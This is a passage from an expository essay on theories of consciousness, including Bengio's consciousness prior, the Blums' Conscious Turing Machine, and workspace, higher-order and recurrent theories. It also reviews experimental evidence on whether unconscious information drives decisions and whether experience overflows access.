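Bengio expects this step to lose information, because people often struggle to put what they picture into words. The conscious state is therefore small compared with hₜ but richer than a sentence.

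He wants such a small state because it makes prediction easier. If a pile of blocks is near the edge of a table, it may be easy to predict that the pile will fall off, but practically impossible to predict where every block will land. A machine that tries to predict every pixel of the next image will spend most of its effort on details that it can't get right. A machine that picks out a few abstract variables can predict the fall, which is what matters.

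But Bengio has no full account of how attention would learn what to select. If the machine were rewarded only for accurate predictions, it would attend to whatever is trivially predictable, such as the wall still being there in a second. He suggests training attention on the rewards the machine gets for its actions, with some added pressure towards variety. The 2017 version of the paper proposes some simple experiments but reports no results. It covers only information that is accessible for report, reasoning and the control of behaviour, and does not address experience.

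In this scheme, the machine's actions follow from its sequence of conscious states, but information outside cₜ can still influence a decision. C takes the whole of hₜ as its input, so an element that never enters the conscious state can affect which other elements do. Suppose a microphone on the robot picks up a crash, and this makes its attention switch to the obstacle on the left. The sound has then influenced the turn even if only the obstacle enters cₜ. So a system can use information unconsciously even if every decision passes through a conscious bottleneck, because some process has to select what enters the conscious state.

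### The Conscious Turing Machine

Blum and Blum (2024), in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, give the workspace a more literal form. Lenore and Manuel Blum are theoretical computer scientists, and their "Conscious Turing Machine" is a mathematical model, not a description of the brain. It has 2²⁴ processors, or about 17 million, which is their rough match for the number of columns of cells in the human cortex. All of the processors work unconsciously. The stage holds a single message, which Blum and Blum call a chunk:

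⟨address, time, gist, value; auxiliary information⟩.

The address identifies the processor that sent the chunk. The gist is the chunk's content, at most eight words long in the machine's internal language. The value is a number whose size shows how much importance the processor assigns to the message and whose sign shows whether the news is good or bad. The auxiliary information contains running totals of the values of competing chunks.

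At every tick of the machine's clock, each processor enters a chunk in a knockout tournament. In the simplest version, a chunk's strength is the size of its value, and a chunk of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b). The winner takes the combined strength, a + b, into the next round. Suppose there are only four chunks, with strengths 4, 1, 3 and 2, and the first two meet each other. The strongest chunk wins this match with probability 4/5. It now has a strength of 5, and so does the winner of the other match, so its chance of winning the tournament is

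4/5 × 5/10 = 4/10,

which is its share of the total strength. If it had met the chunk of strength 3 first, its chance would have been 4/7 × 7/10, which is also 4/10. Blum and Blum prove that this holds for a tournament of any size. A processor's chance of reaching the stage depends on how important it rates its message and not on its place in the draw. No central manager has to decide what matters, which they count as an advantage over Baars's version. A weaker chunk also gets through from time to time. If the strongest always won, a chunk with a value of 1,025 would permanently shut out one with a value of 1,024.

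With 17 million processors, the tournament takes 24 rounds, and one tick later every processor receives the winning chunk. Blum and Blum define "conscious attention" as all the processors receiving this chunk simultaneously, and they relate it to Block's access consciousness. At ten ticks a second, selecting a chunk would take 2.4 seconds. They note that having eight chunks compete in each match would cut this to 0.8 seconds, which is closer to what happens in a brain.

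The machine can also act without broadcasting anything. When two processors reach the stage one after the other, a direct link forms between them, and they can then exchange messages without broadcasting them. A machine learning to ride a bicycle would at first send nearly every message through the stage. Later, most messages would travel along links, and the machine could swerve away from an oncoming car in less time than a tournament takes. If its broadcasting system then shut down, it would carry on as what Blum and Blum call an "unconscious zombie", using the skills it had already acquired. The processors keep no record of the messages they exchange over links, so the machine could not fully explain why it had swerved, much like the driver who can recall almost nothing of the last ten minutes.

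Blum and Blum also claim that the machine would have experiences, which they call "conscious awareness". Conscious awareness requires every processor to "unpack" the chunk, or look up what its words refer to in a shared record of past broadcasts. They adopt as an axiom that unpacking a chunk evokes a subjective experience. Their theorem that the machine has unified experiences follows from this axiom and a similar one, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts the axioms. The model is more useful for showing that competition, broadcast and unconscious action can all have precise definitions.

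By definition, the machine pays conscious attention to a chunk only if all its processors receive it. If one processor out of 17 million misses the chunk, the machine no longer meets the definition, even though its behaviour may barely change. A brain can hardly work like this, since no content reaches every circuit in it. Dehaene and Naccache themselves think that some circuits, such as those controlling blood pressure, have no connection to the workspace. But if broadcast means reaching many processes instead of all of them, the broadcast reading needs a cut-off, just as influence did.

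### Theories that locate consciousness elsewhere

The main objection to workspace theory in *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness* is that it is unclear how global processing must be for experience to arise. The paper's example is driving without any experience of doing so, which seems to involve rather global processing. Workspace theorists can reply with Dehaene and Naccache's 2001 claim that consciousness is characterised by a style of brain activity, namely self-sustaining, long-distance loops. An experienced driver's brain might be very busy without such a loop carrying information about the bend in the road. The strength of this reply depends on whether the loops really do start at a definite point.

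*Neural Computations* defends a higher-order theory. In the best-known version, due to the philosopher David Rosenthal, a mental state is conscious only if the person has a thought that she is in that state. The reasoning is that if someone is in no way aware of seeing something, we would call her seeing it unconscious. Suppose the driver steers around the bend while her workspace is occupied by the argument she had at work. A workspace theorist says that she is unaware of the bend because her brain hasn't broadcast it. Rosenthal would say that she is unaware of it because she has no thought that she is seeing it, and that without that thought she would still be unaware of it even if her brain had broadcast it to every other process. On his view, she could in principle also be aware of something her brain had not broadcast, if she had the right kind of thought about it.

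Workspace theorists have moved some way towards this view. Dehaene and Naccache now say that a conscious machine would need to monitor itself as well as broadcast information, for example by detecting its own errors and tracking what it does and doesn't know. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that consciousness requires entry into the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". If entry were enough, a simple system could be conscious of a sound without representing anything about itself.

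The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory also makes awareness depend on a representation of oneself. Graziano argues that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of attention, much as it controls movement using a simplified model of the body. The model leaves out the neurons and represents attention as something intangible that takes hold of objects. He thinks this is why people are convinced that they have a nonphysical inner awareness. On this theory, the driver's brain could attend to the bend and steer by it without her being aware of it, if the model failed to register her attention to it. Dehaene sees Graziano's model as similar to the self-knowledge in his own theory.

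Victor Lamme, a Dutch neuroscientist, thinks people experience much more than these theories allow. Signals from the eyes first sweep forward through the visual areas towards the front of the brain, and then higher areas send signals back to lower ones, forming loops. Lamme holds that loops within the visual areas are enough for experience, and that wider loops, which include the frontal and parietal areas, add the ability to report it. One of his reasons is that the forward sweep can travel far through the brain without the person seeing anything, while interrupting the loops stops the person from seeing a stimulus. To him, this suggests that experience depends on the loops rather than on how far a signal travels.

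Under Lamme's recurrent processing theory, the driver may have experienced the bend even though her brain never broadcast it. The theory requires only that the bend set up loops in her visual cortex. If the information went straight through to her hands in one direction, she didn't experience it. Workspace theory rules out experience without broadcast. As *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* explains, under that theory the brain's specialised networks have no experience of their own, not even a "micro-consciousness". Lamme and Block, by contrast, believe that many of the states Dehaene calls preconscious are experiences the person can't report.

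Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, starts from features that he takes every experience to have, rather than from decisions. One feature is unity, so someone looking at a room has a single experience of it rather than separate experiences of its left and right halves. Tononi infers that the physical basis of an experience must be a system whose parts affect one another so thoroughly that dividing it would destroy some of its causal structure. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much would be lost. A chain of one-way connections has a Φ of zero, so the robot's wheel readings, which pass straight to the steering, would not contribute to any experience, and neither would information that steers a driver in the same one-way fashion. But if the circuits that handle the bend belong to the brain's most integrated system, the bend could be part of the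 driver's experience without any broadcast, and even without affecting what she does.

Blum and Blum argue that these theories are largely compatible, and suggest that their own machine would have a high Φ because it contains so much feedback. Tononi would not accept this without knowing how the machine was built. He holds that Φ depends on a device's physical connections, not the program it runs, so the same machine simulated on an ordinary computer might have almost no Φ. The theories also differ on whether the driver experienced the bend, and asking her won't show which is right. If she says she doesn't remember it, Lamme can reply that she experienced it but her brain never passed it to the systems she uses to answer questions.

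## Does information outside awareness drive decisions?

If awareness were simply the information that influences a person's decisions, changing something she is unaware of could never change what she decides. To test this, researchers have to show that a change altered her decision. They also have to show that she was unaware of what they changed, which has proved much harder.

The answer also depends on what counts as a decision. Someone who picks up a cup has decided to drink, but her brain has also set how far to open her fingers and when to close them. The evidence that information outside awareness influences movements like these is much stronger than the evidence that it influences whether she drinks.

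### Guiding the hand

In 1988, carbon monoxide from a faulty water heater damaged visual areas on both sides of the brain of a woman known as D.F. She could still see colours and textures but could no longer recognise objects by their shape. Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues (1991) gave her a card and placed her in front of a slotted disc that they could turn to any angle. She did little better than chance when they asked her to hold the card at the same angle as the slot. But when they asked her to post it through the slot, she turned her hand to the correct angle as she reached, and did nearly as well as people with undamaged brains.

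Goodale and Milner concluded that one visual pathway supports recognition and another guides movement, and that only the first was badly damaged in D.F. If they are right, D.F. could use the angle of the slot only to guide movement, just as only the delivery robot's steering could use its wheel readings.

D.F. is a single patient, and the gap between what she can report and what her hand can do is probably real but smaller than it first appeared. Marc Himmelbach and colleagues (2012) compared her results with those of a larger group of healthy people and found that her movements were not entirely normal. Thomas Schenk (2012) used a mirror so that D.F. reached for an object she could see but felt nothing when her fingers closed. Her grip no longer matched the object's size, which suggested that she had been using touch to correct it. Robert Whitwell and colleagues (2014) then varied the width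 of the object she saw while keeping the width of the object she touched the same. Her grip still varied with the width she saw, which she could not have learned by touch.

Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale (1995) looked for a similar gap in healthy people. A disc surrounded by small circles looks bigger than the same disc surrounded by large ones. They had people pick up solid discs in this kind of display and measured how far the finger and thumb opened before touching the disc. The opening depended mostly on the disc's true size, even when people misjudged it.

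Other researchers objected that people had compared two discs when judging size but reached for only one. Karl Kopiske and colleagues (2016) matched the two tasks more closely and tested 144 people in four laboratories, after publishing their analysis plan. The illusion affected grasping about as much as judgement. Whitwell and Goodale replied that the original experiment depended on the contrast between two displays, and that showing one disc at a time had removed it. This dispute makes the illusion poor evidence that grasping uses information people are unaware of.

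A simpler experiment gives better evidence. Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc (1986) asked people to reach for a small light and sometimes moved it while their eyes were jumping towards it. People see very little during such a jump, and the participants did not notice that the light had moved. Their hands went to the new position anyway. Information they were unaware of therefore changed their movement, but it only affected how they reached for the light, which they had already decided to touch.

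### Evidence hidden from view

Information people are unaware of can influence their choice between answers. Vlassova, Donkin and Pearson (2014), in *Unconscious information changes decision accuracy but not confidence*, asked people whether a cloud of grey dots was drifting left or right. For part of the time, they showed the grey dots to one eye and brightly coloured, randomly moving dots to the other. The coloured dots dominated, so people were not aware of the grey ones. People answered more accurately when the hidden dots moved in the same direction as the visible grey dots, and less accurately when they moved the other way. This happened whether the hidden dots came before or after the visible ones. People's confidence did not rise with their accuracy.

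Vlassova and colleagues explained this with a diffusion model, in which the brain adds up noisy evidence over time and chooses the side that the total favours. Suppose that each tenth of a second of visible dots adds 0.25 units in favour of the right answer on average, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. After four tenths of a second, the total has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and it favours the right answer on 69% of trials. Now suppose that four tenths of a second of hidden dots add 0.1 units each, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The new average is 1.4, the new standard deviation is

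√(4 × 1² + 4 × 0.8²) ≈ 2.56,

and accuracy rises to 71%. These numbers are invented, but the fitted model had the same form: hiding the dots reduced both the rate at which evidence built up and its variability, without eliminating either.

By the same arithmetic, hidden dots alone should give 60% accuracy. But Vlassova and colleagues found that people could use them only if some visible evidence was also present, so something besides addition must determine whether hidden evidence counts. Perhaps people start collecting evidence only once they see something to judge. The finding is narrower than the Medical Xpress headline *Study offers evidence of unconscious thinking impacting conscious decision making* (2014) suggests, because the hidden dots adjusted a judgement that people were already making about dots they could see.

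The unchanged confidence is also weaker evidence of unawareness than it seems, because confidence does not always track accuracy, even when a stimulus is plainly visible. One reason is that people give more weight to evidence for the answer they chose than to evidence against it.

Matsumiya and Arai (2024), in *Does Unconscious Information Improve Perceptual Decision-making?*, later followed the same procedure but hid the dots more reliably with continuous flash suppression, in which a rapid series of patterns shown to one eye keeps the other eye's image out of awareness. Hidden motion in the first few hundred milliseconds no longer improved accuracy. They suspect that people in the earlier experiments had been partly aware of the motion. The stronger method may also have blocked so much of the signal that nothing useful remained. Most experiments of this kind face the same problem, because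 suppression strong enough to prevent awareness may also destroy the information.

In *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026) hid words in the same way throughout but varied how hard the decision was. They showed 40 Polish speakers a word for about 32 milliseconds between two strings of random letters. In the simplest task, the hidden word completed a sentence such as "Edward is clever" or "Edward is stupid", and participants said whether they would advise a friend to hire him. In the next task, they first read that Mary wanted to hire a physicist, and the hidden word said whether John was a physicist or an accountant. In the hardest task, Mary wanted someone with a science degree, so participants had to infer that a physicist would qualify.

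Participants answered correctly 58% of the time in the simplest task, 54% in the second and 52% in the third. Guessing would give 50%, so the last result could easily be due to chance. When the word was plainly visible, they were right 94% of the time.

These percentages give a rough measure of influence. If a participant follows the hidden word on a fraction q of trials and guesses on the rest, she will be right on a fraction 0.5 + q/2 of them all. A score of 58% then means that the word determined about 16% of her answers. For the second task, the figure is 8%.

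Before the experiment, Remiszewski and colleagues adjusted the timing for each person until they could barely tell real words from invented ones. In the final test of this ability, participants averaged 51%. With 40 people, the margin of error extends to about 53%. If people glimpsed words equally often in both tasks, a few conscious glimpses could therefore explain most of the 54%, but not the 58%. The results also call for caution because participants did not say on each trial whether they had seen anything, and the simplest task used different words and stories from the others. The data also don't show whether influence falls off gradually or drops after the simplest task.

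Some researchers doubt that people perceive masked images unconsciously at all. In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* (2015), Peters and Lau found no sign of it in a test designed not to depend on how willing people are to say they saw something.

### Hunches and distraction

Some of the most famous claims concern larger choices, such as which gamble to take or which car to buy. In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks reviewed much of this research and found little convincing evidence for unconscious influences. Their main criticism was that researchers had measured awareness badly.

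They argue that a test of awareness should be reliable, so that a wish to please the experimenter, for example, does not change the answers. It should be immediate, because people forget. It should be sensitive, with the same memory cues people had when they chose. And it should be relevant, with questions about the information people actually used.

The Iowa gambling task shows how much sensitivity can matter. A player draws cards from four decks. In two of them, every card wins $100, but occasional penalties add up to $1,250 over ten cards, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card, but their penalties add up to $250 over ten cards, for a net gain of $250. Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1997) gave the game to ten healthy people and to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area above the eyes. They measured how much the players sweated before each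 choice and periodically asked them what they knew and felt about the game.

The healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat before drawing from them, while they still couldn't say that anything was wrong. Most reported a hunch by about the fiftieth card, and seven could explain the game by about the eightieth. The patients didn't sweat in advance and kept choosing badly, including three who could explain which decks were bad. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious signals guide people's choices before conscious knowledge does.

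Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) repeated the game with more detailed questions, asking players to rate each deck and estimate how much it would win or lose them. Players who chose well nearly always knew which decks were better, and often showed this knowledge before they consistently acted on it. Bechara and colleagues (2005) replied that bodily signals could help people choose even when they had conscious knowledge. They argued that knowledge wasn't enough, because the patients who knew which decks were bad chose them anyway. This is a reasonable defence of the role of emotion in decisions, but it doesn't support the original claim that healthy players relied on information they were unaware of.

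Detailed questions may prompt people to work out something they hadn't yet noticed. Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey (2007) avoided this by having players bet on each choice rather than describe the decks. The players picked good decks for some time before they started betting heavily on them. But a player may bet little because she dislikes risk, even if she knows which deck is better. The Iowa task therefore leaves it unclear whether people start choosing well before they know why.

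The idea of "deliberation without attention" has held up less well. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2006) gave people facts about four imaginary cars, one of which had the most good features. Some people then thought about the choice for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. When there were 12 facts about each car, about 60% of the distracted group chose the best one, compared with around a quarter of those who thought about it, which is about what chance would give. Dijksterhuis suggested that unconscious thought can weigh many facts at once, while conscious thought can handle only a few.

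The original experiment had only about 20 people in each group. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) ran a similar experiment with 399 people and found no advantage for distraction. They also reviewed the earlier studies and found that the positive results came mainly from small samples. The original result also has a simpler explanation. People may form an impression of each car as they read, and distraction may just stop them from talking themselves out of it.

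### Explaining one's own choices

In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct knowledge of why they do things, and that when they explain their behavior correctly, they do so by applying common-sense theories about causes, much as an observer would. In one study, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

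Newell and Shanks think the shoppers may have been right to deny that position influenced their choice. Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair if it seems at least as good as the last. She will end up with the pair on the right, but she will have chosen it by comparing quality. They compare her to someone who views flats on four successive days and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice of flat.

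Position did influence the shopper by the definition used so far, though, because she would have chosen a different pair if someone had rearranged the stockings. Newell and Shanks distinguish this remote cause from the information that prompted her choice when she made it, which was that the last pair seemed no worse than the one before. She was aware of that information, but not of how the order had shaped her impression.

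A similar problem affects research on implicit learning, in which people study strings of letters generated by hidden rules and later recognise new strings that follow the same rules. Most can't state the rules, but they may recognise a new string because it resembles one they remember or contains a familiar sequence. If so, they can do the task without learning the rules, even unconsciously, and asking them about the rules doesn't test the knowledge they used.

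Newell and Shanks also dispute the claim that people explain their behaviour no better than observers do. Later experiments found that people can often predict their own responses better than observers who know only the public facts. So people have some knowledge of their reasons that observers lack, even if it is unreliable.

Choice blindness shows how unreliable people's explanations of their own choices can be. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. On a few trials, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed at the time on only about 13% of these trials. On the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected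 face had, such as earrings.

The effect has held up better than most in this field. Johansson, Hall and their colleagues have since found it in people's choices of jam and tea, and in their answers to moral and political questions. The effect is good evidence that a fluent, sincere explanation may not describe what caused a choice. But it doesn't show that the participants made the original choice unconsciously. Someone could prefer a face for reasons she was aware of, forget them a few seconds later and invent new ones when handed the wrong photograph.

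### Deciding when to move

The physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues (1983) asked a handful of students to flex a hand whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot circle a clock face. The students noted where the spot was when they first felt the urge to move. The urge they reported came about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but a slow build-up of electrical activity over the scalp, called the readiness potential, began about 550 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act before the person is aware of intending it.

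Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues (2008) scanned the brains of 14 people who pressed a button with the left or right hand whenever they liked, and trained a program to predict the hand from patterns of brain activity. The program did better than chance up to about seven seconds before people said they had decided, but it was right only about 60% of the time. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska (2012) showed that a program could do about as well using only a person's previous choices, because people trying to act at random tend to fall into patterns. The early brain activity may therefore reflect a habit or a slight leaning rather than a decision already made.

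Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Dehaene (2012) offered another explanation of the readiness potential. They suggested that when nothing in particular tells a person to move, random fluctuations in her brain activity determine when she does. In their model, activity x changes over each short interval Δt by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt,

where I is a weak, constant push towards moving, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, ξ is a random number drawn afresh at every step and c is the size of the noise. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, which is below the threshold for movement. The person moves only when a random fluctuation carries x over the threshold.

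This explains the slow build-up in the readiness potential, which researchers see by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity before it. In the model, movement always comes just after x has reached the threshold, so the average rises towards the threshold even if nothing had been decided when the rise began. Similarly, if we filmed a cork bobbing at random on choppy water and averaged only the seconds before it touched a mark above the surface, we would see a smooth rise. Schurger and colleagues also interrupted people with a click and told them to press the button as soon as they heard it. The fastest responses followed a slow drift in brain activity like the readiness potential, as one would expect if the activity happened to be near the threshold when the click came.

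If this is right, Libet misidentified when the brain decides. In the model, processes outside awareness still play a role, because a different random fluctuation would have led the person to move at a different time. But she had already agreed to move and had no reason to prefer one moment to another.

Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) compared choices of this kind with choices that mattered. People pressed a button to choose between two charities. Sometimes their choice decided which charity might receive $1,000, and sometimes they knew that both would receive the same amount whatever they chose. The usual readiness potential preceded the choices that made no difference, but was largely absent before those that did. So it would be a mistake to generalise from Libet's hand movements to decisions about where to live or how to vote.

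### Inputs, movements and deliberate choice

Newell and Shanks study how people choose among several actions. They exclude low-level visual computations and discuss movement only briefly, so their scepticism doesn't apply to most of the best evidence, such as the reaching experiment with the jumping light.

Several psychologists and philosophers objected to their review for other reasons. Ryan Ogilvie and Peter Carruthers agreed that researchers needed better tests of consciousness, but thought that general scepticism about unconscious processes was unwarranted. Matthew Finkbeiner and Max Coltheart replied that the well-known problems with research on subliminal perception were no reason to dismiss all of it. A flawed test of awareness doesn't show that people were aware. Maia and McClelland found positive evidence that their players knew about the decks, but in many other studies nobody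 knows whether the participants were aware. In 2013, the psychologist Ran Hassin had argued that unconscious processes can carry out every basic function that conscious ones can. The results with cars and hidden words give little support to that claim.

The version of the identity claim based on influence fails even if Newell and Shanks are right about all the disputed experiments. Suppose someone hears a shout on her left and decides to turn that way. She is not aware of the difference in the sound's arrival time at her two ears, but reversing it would have made her turn right. Information outside her awareness therefore influenced a deliberate choice.

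One could defend the claim with the distinction Newell and Shanks applied to the stockings. The difference in timing influenced the listener only by changing the direction she heard the shout come from, which she was aware of. So perhaps awareness consists of the information that bears directly on a choice at the moment a person makes it. To refute this narrower claim, researchers would need to find information outside awareness that changes what someone deliberately chooses without first changing anything she is aware of. The jumping light bypasses awareness, but it affects only how a person carries out a choice. The hidden words come closer because they changed people's answers to a question, but they settled only about one answer in six when the question was easiest, and perhaps none when it required an inference.

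## Is there experience beyond what a person can report and use?

If awareness is the information that drives decisions, then people have no experiences they can't use. The typist's backache may never change what she types, but she could mention it or take a painkiller, so it is consistent with the view that awareness is information available for use. An experience she could never report, remember or act on would contradict that view.

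A person who can't report an experience may still be able to use it. Block points out in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007) that brain damage can leave people unable to produce or understand language, and that paralysis can take away control of every muscle. Someone with both conditions could report nothing, but there is no reason to think she would stop feeling pain, and she could still want it to end. It is harder to determine whether an experience can occur without reaching the systems a person uses to reason and decide.

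### Letters in a flash

Much of the debate goes back to a Harvard doctoral thesis on how much people can see in a single glance. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, showed five observers cards of letters and digits for a twentieth of a second. When he asked them to write down everything on a card with three rows of four symbols, they got 4.3 of the 12 right on average. With smaller cards, extending the exposure to half a second made no consistent difference. Yet observers in such experiments insist that they saw more than they can remember.

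Sperling checked this the way a teacher checks what a class knows, by asking about a random part of the material. As soon as the flash ended, a high, middle or low tone told the observers which row to write down. They now got about three of the four symbols right. Since they couldn't know in advance which row he would ask for, he inferred that about three symbols from every row were still available when the tone sounded:

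3.03 symbols per row × 3 rows ≈ 9.1 symbols.

The averages for individual observers ranged from 8.1 to 11.0. When the tone came a second late, observers got only 38% of the row right, which corresponds to 4.6 of the 12 symbols, hardly more than they got when reporting the whole card.

Sperling calculated that 9.1 symbols carry 40.6 bits, about as much as the typist produces in four seconds. His method shows that this information was in the observers' brains just after the flash, but not that they experienced it.

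### Block's overflow argument

Block argues that people in these experiments experience most of the letters in enough detail to tell them apart, while having access to only a few. He says that experience "overflows" access. The participants say that they see all or nearly all of the letters, and the tone shows that their brains do retain most of the shapes. But people report and compare things using working memory, which holds only about four items.

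Any particular letter could still be accessed. In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), Block compares the letters to lottery tickets, any of which could win although most must lose. He had earlier made the bolder claim that Sperling's experiment directly showed experiences that people couldn't access.

The weaker claim would still refute workspace theory, because people would experience letters that never entered the workspace. But it is compatible with Chalmers's view that experience and availability occur together. Each letter was available until it faded, since the observer could have reported it if the right tone had sounded.

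One worry is that the observers were reading an afterimage in their eyes. Rogier Landman, Henk Spekreijse and Lamme (2003) found a similar result over a longer period. They showed people eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then the rectangles again, and asked whether one had turned. If a line marked the relevant rectangle only when the second set appeared, people performed as if they had retained four. If the line appeared during the blank, up to a second and a half after the rectangles had gone, they performed as if they had retained six or seven.

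Ilja Sligte and colleagues (2008) tested the afterimage explanation with a flash of light. People normally did better with high-contrast pictures just after the pictures disappeared, but a flash at that point removed the advantage, as expected if it came from the retina. A second later, people could still remember far more than four items, and a flash then had no effect. In another experiment, a magnetic pulse to part of the prefrontal cortex impaired working memory but not this larger, more fragile memory store.

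So people probably have a large visual memory that is separate from working memory and doesn't depend on the retina. Researchers disagree about whether people experience what is in it.

### Loops without access

Lamme thinks there is, since his theory requires only loops of activity within the visual areas for experience. *The methodological puzzle* quotes his view that processing of this kind "cannot directly influence motor control" or the other functions a person needs for direct report. If Lamme is right, a great deal of experience has no immediate effect on what anyone does.

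Lamme starts from the unreliability of reports. A patient may say that he sees nothing on his left and then draw the object there with his left hand. He thinks which response we believe will depend on how important we already considered language, so he wants neuroscience to decide. The local loops, unlike the one-way sweep before them, are the same kind of process as the wider loops that allow report, so Lamme puts the boundary of consciousness where the loops begin.

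Someone who disagrees with Lamme can accept all the neuroscience. When disrupting the local loops makes a person stop seeing a stimulus, it also stops the signal from reaching the frontal areas, so the result doesn't show whether seeing the stimulus depends on the loops or on the frontal areas. And according to Block, Lamme claims only that adopting his definition of consciousness is the way to make the subject scientific, not that the definition is correct.

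A patient known as G.K. shows why the question is hard to answer. He could identify an object on either side when it appeared alone, but when objects appeared on both sides, he said he saw only the one on the right. Geraint Rees and colleagues scanned his brain and found that the area that normally responds to faces was almost as active when he denied seeing a face on the left as when he said he saw one. G.K. may have experienced the face without knowing it, or experiencing a face may require something more that was missing. We can't tell which from his report, because he would deny seeing the face in either case.

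It is hard to test whether people have experiences they can't report, and Block calls this the methodological puzzle of consciousness research. Our access to an experience might be part of what the experience is, so we can't extrapolate from experiences people report to those they don't in the way we extrapolate about water. We are confident that water in galaxies we can never observe is H₂O, because nobody thinks our access to water is part of what water is.

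He proposes looking for the theory that best explains all the evidence, not only reports. If the brain has a large visual store and a small working memory, and people say they see more than they can report, he thinks the simplest account is that the large store holds what they see. Balog, in *Psychology, Neuroscience, and the Consciousness Dilemma*, denies that scientific evidence can settle the matter. She argues that if the concept of experience already implies access, there is nothing to discover, and if it doesn't, the evidence will always fall short.

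Some philosophers find it hard to make sense of experience without access. They argue that if there is something it is like for a person to see a letter, she must in some way be aware of seeing it. Block accepts this but says the awareness can be automatic or built into the experience itself, and need not involve noticing or thinking. He mentions Ernest Sosa's suggestion that we experience our experiences only in the trivial sense in which we smile our smiles. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Access* (2011) replies that no existing account of such non-cognitive access explains what it needs to. This complaint is fair, although the critics have no agreed account of experience either.

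### A summary and a second look

Block's opponents can explain Sperling's results without overflow. Suppose that before the tone an observer experiences only rows of something letter-like, while her brain unconsciously stores the particular shapes. The tone then directs her attention to one row, and the four shapes in that row enter her awareness. She will write down as many letters as Block predicts. She may also insist that she saw every letter in the display, just as someone might think the light in her fridge is always on because it is on whenever she checks.

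People are poor at judging the size of one circle in a group but good at judging the circles' average size. Dennett, Cohen and Kanwisher (2016) argue in *What is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?* that summaries like this cover the whole visual field, which is why it doesn't seem empty outside the centre of attention. On their view, people see more than four objects, but still far less than they think.

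*An embarrassment of richnesses* raises a difficulty for this view. If the experience of a crowd of circles consists of their average size, then all the circles should look the same size, but they don't. One could answer that the summary includes more than an average. *Demystifying visual awareness*, for example, proposes that the visual system measures many statistics across the whole field of view. Hansmann-Roth, Kristjánsson and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociating implicit and explicit ensemble representations reveals the limits of visual perception*, also found that people have more information about a group than the summaries they explicitly report contain. But the more detail the summary contains, the less sparse the view becomes, since a sufficiently detailed summary of 12 letters would distinguish an R from a K.

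Two experiments seem to support the sparse view more directly. Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider (2009) showed people 12 letters for half a second, sometimes with one rotated or flipped. A tone told people which row to report, and on some trials they then also had to pick out symbols they thought had been on the screen. If the altered letter was in a row they didn't have to report, they sometimes picked out its normal version. Apparently they had seen a few fragments and assumed a complete letter.

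Block replies that the experiment weakened the memory it was meant to test. It used low-contrast letters and flashed a pattern immediately afterward to disrupt any afterimage. As a result, people could report only about 1.5 letters from a row of four, or 4.4 out of 12 by Sperling's calculation, which is barely more than working memory can hold. Even then, the illusion occurred only about 10 to 15% of the time. Block accepts that people experience fragments of letters, as long as the fragments are usually enough to tell one letter from another.

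Michael Cohen, Thomas Botch and Caroline Robertson (2020) used a virtual reality headset that tracked people's eyes as they looked around street scenes and other real places. The headset showed colour near the point where they were looking and gradually turned everything else grey. In the most extreme condition, less than 5% of the display was in colour, and almost a third of people didn't notice. Many also missed large losses of colour even while deliberately attending to the edges of the scene.

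This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on people's impression that they see everything in detail. A person can think she sees a fully coloured world when hardly any of it is coloured, so Sperling's observers may also be wrong when they say they saw all the letters. Defenders of rich experience could reply that the person's experience turned grey without her noticing, since noticing a change requires comparing what she sees now with what she saw before. (Block explains other failures to notice changes this way.) Or they could say that her brain filled in the missing colour, so her experience was as rich as she thought but inaccurate.

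Each side can fit its account to the results by adjusting a quantity that no one has observed. Defenders of overflow can say that a person experienced a detail but didn't access it, while their opponents can say that her brain stored the detail but she didn't experience it. Both accounts are compatible with a high score after the tone and with a failure to notice a rotated letter.

Block offers some evidence against unconscious storage. David Soto and colleagues (2011) showed people a striped patch hidden by a mask and asked them to compare its tilt with that of a visible patch several seconds later. People who said they had seen nothing were right just over 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Block argues that a memory this weak could hardly hold five or more rectangles for several seconds. But masks weaken the signal itself, and Landman's rectangles were in plain view. Dehaene's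 preconscious contents involve strong sensory activity, so they could presumably last longer than the memory of Soto's patch did.

Better reports might narrow the disagreement. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya* discusses using people's free descriptions of what they see, or drawings by skilled artists, because asking which letter was in which position may miss much of an experience. These reports could show that people have access to more than four items' worth of detail, but they could not reveal an experience people have no access to, because people couldn't describe or draw it either.

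Neither account is established yet, but the case for overflow relies heavily on an impression that experience is rich, which the colour experiment shows to be unreliable.

### A second subject in the same head

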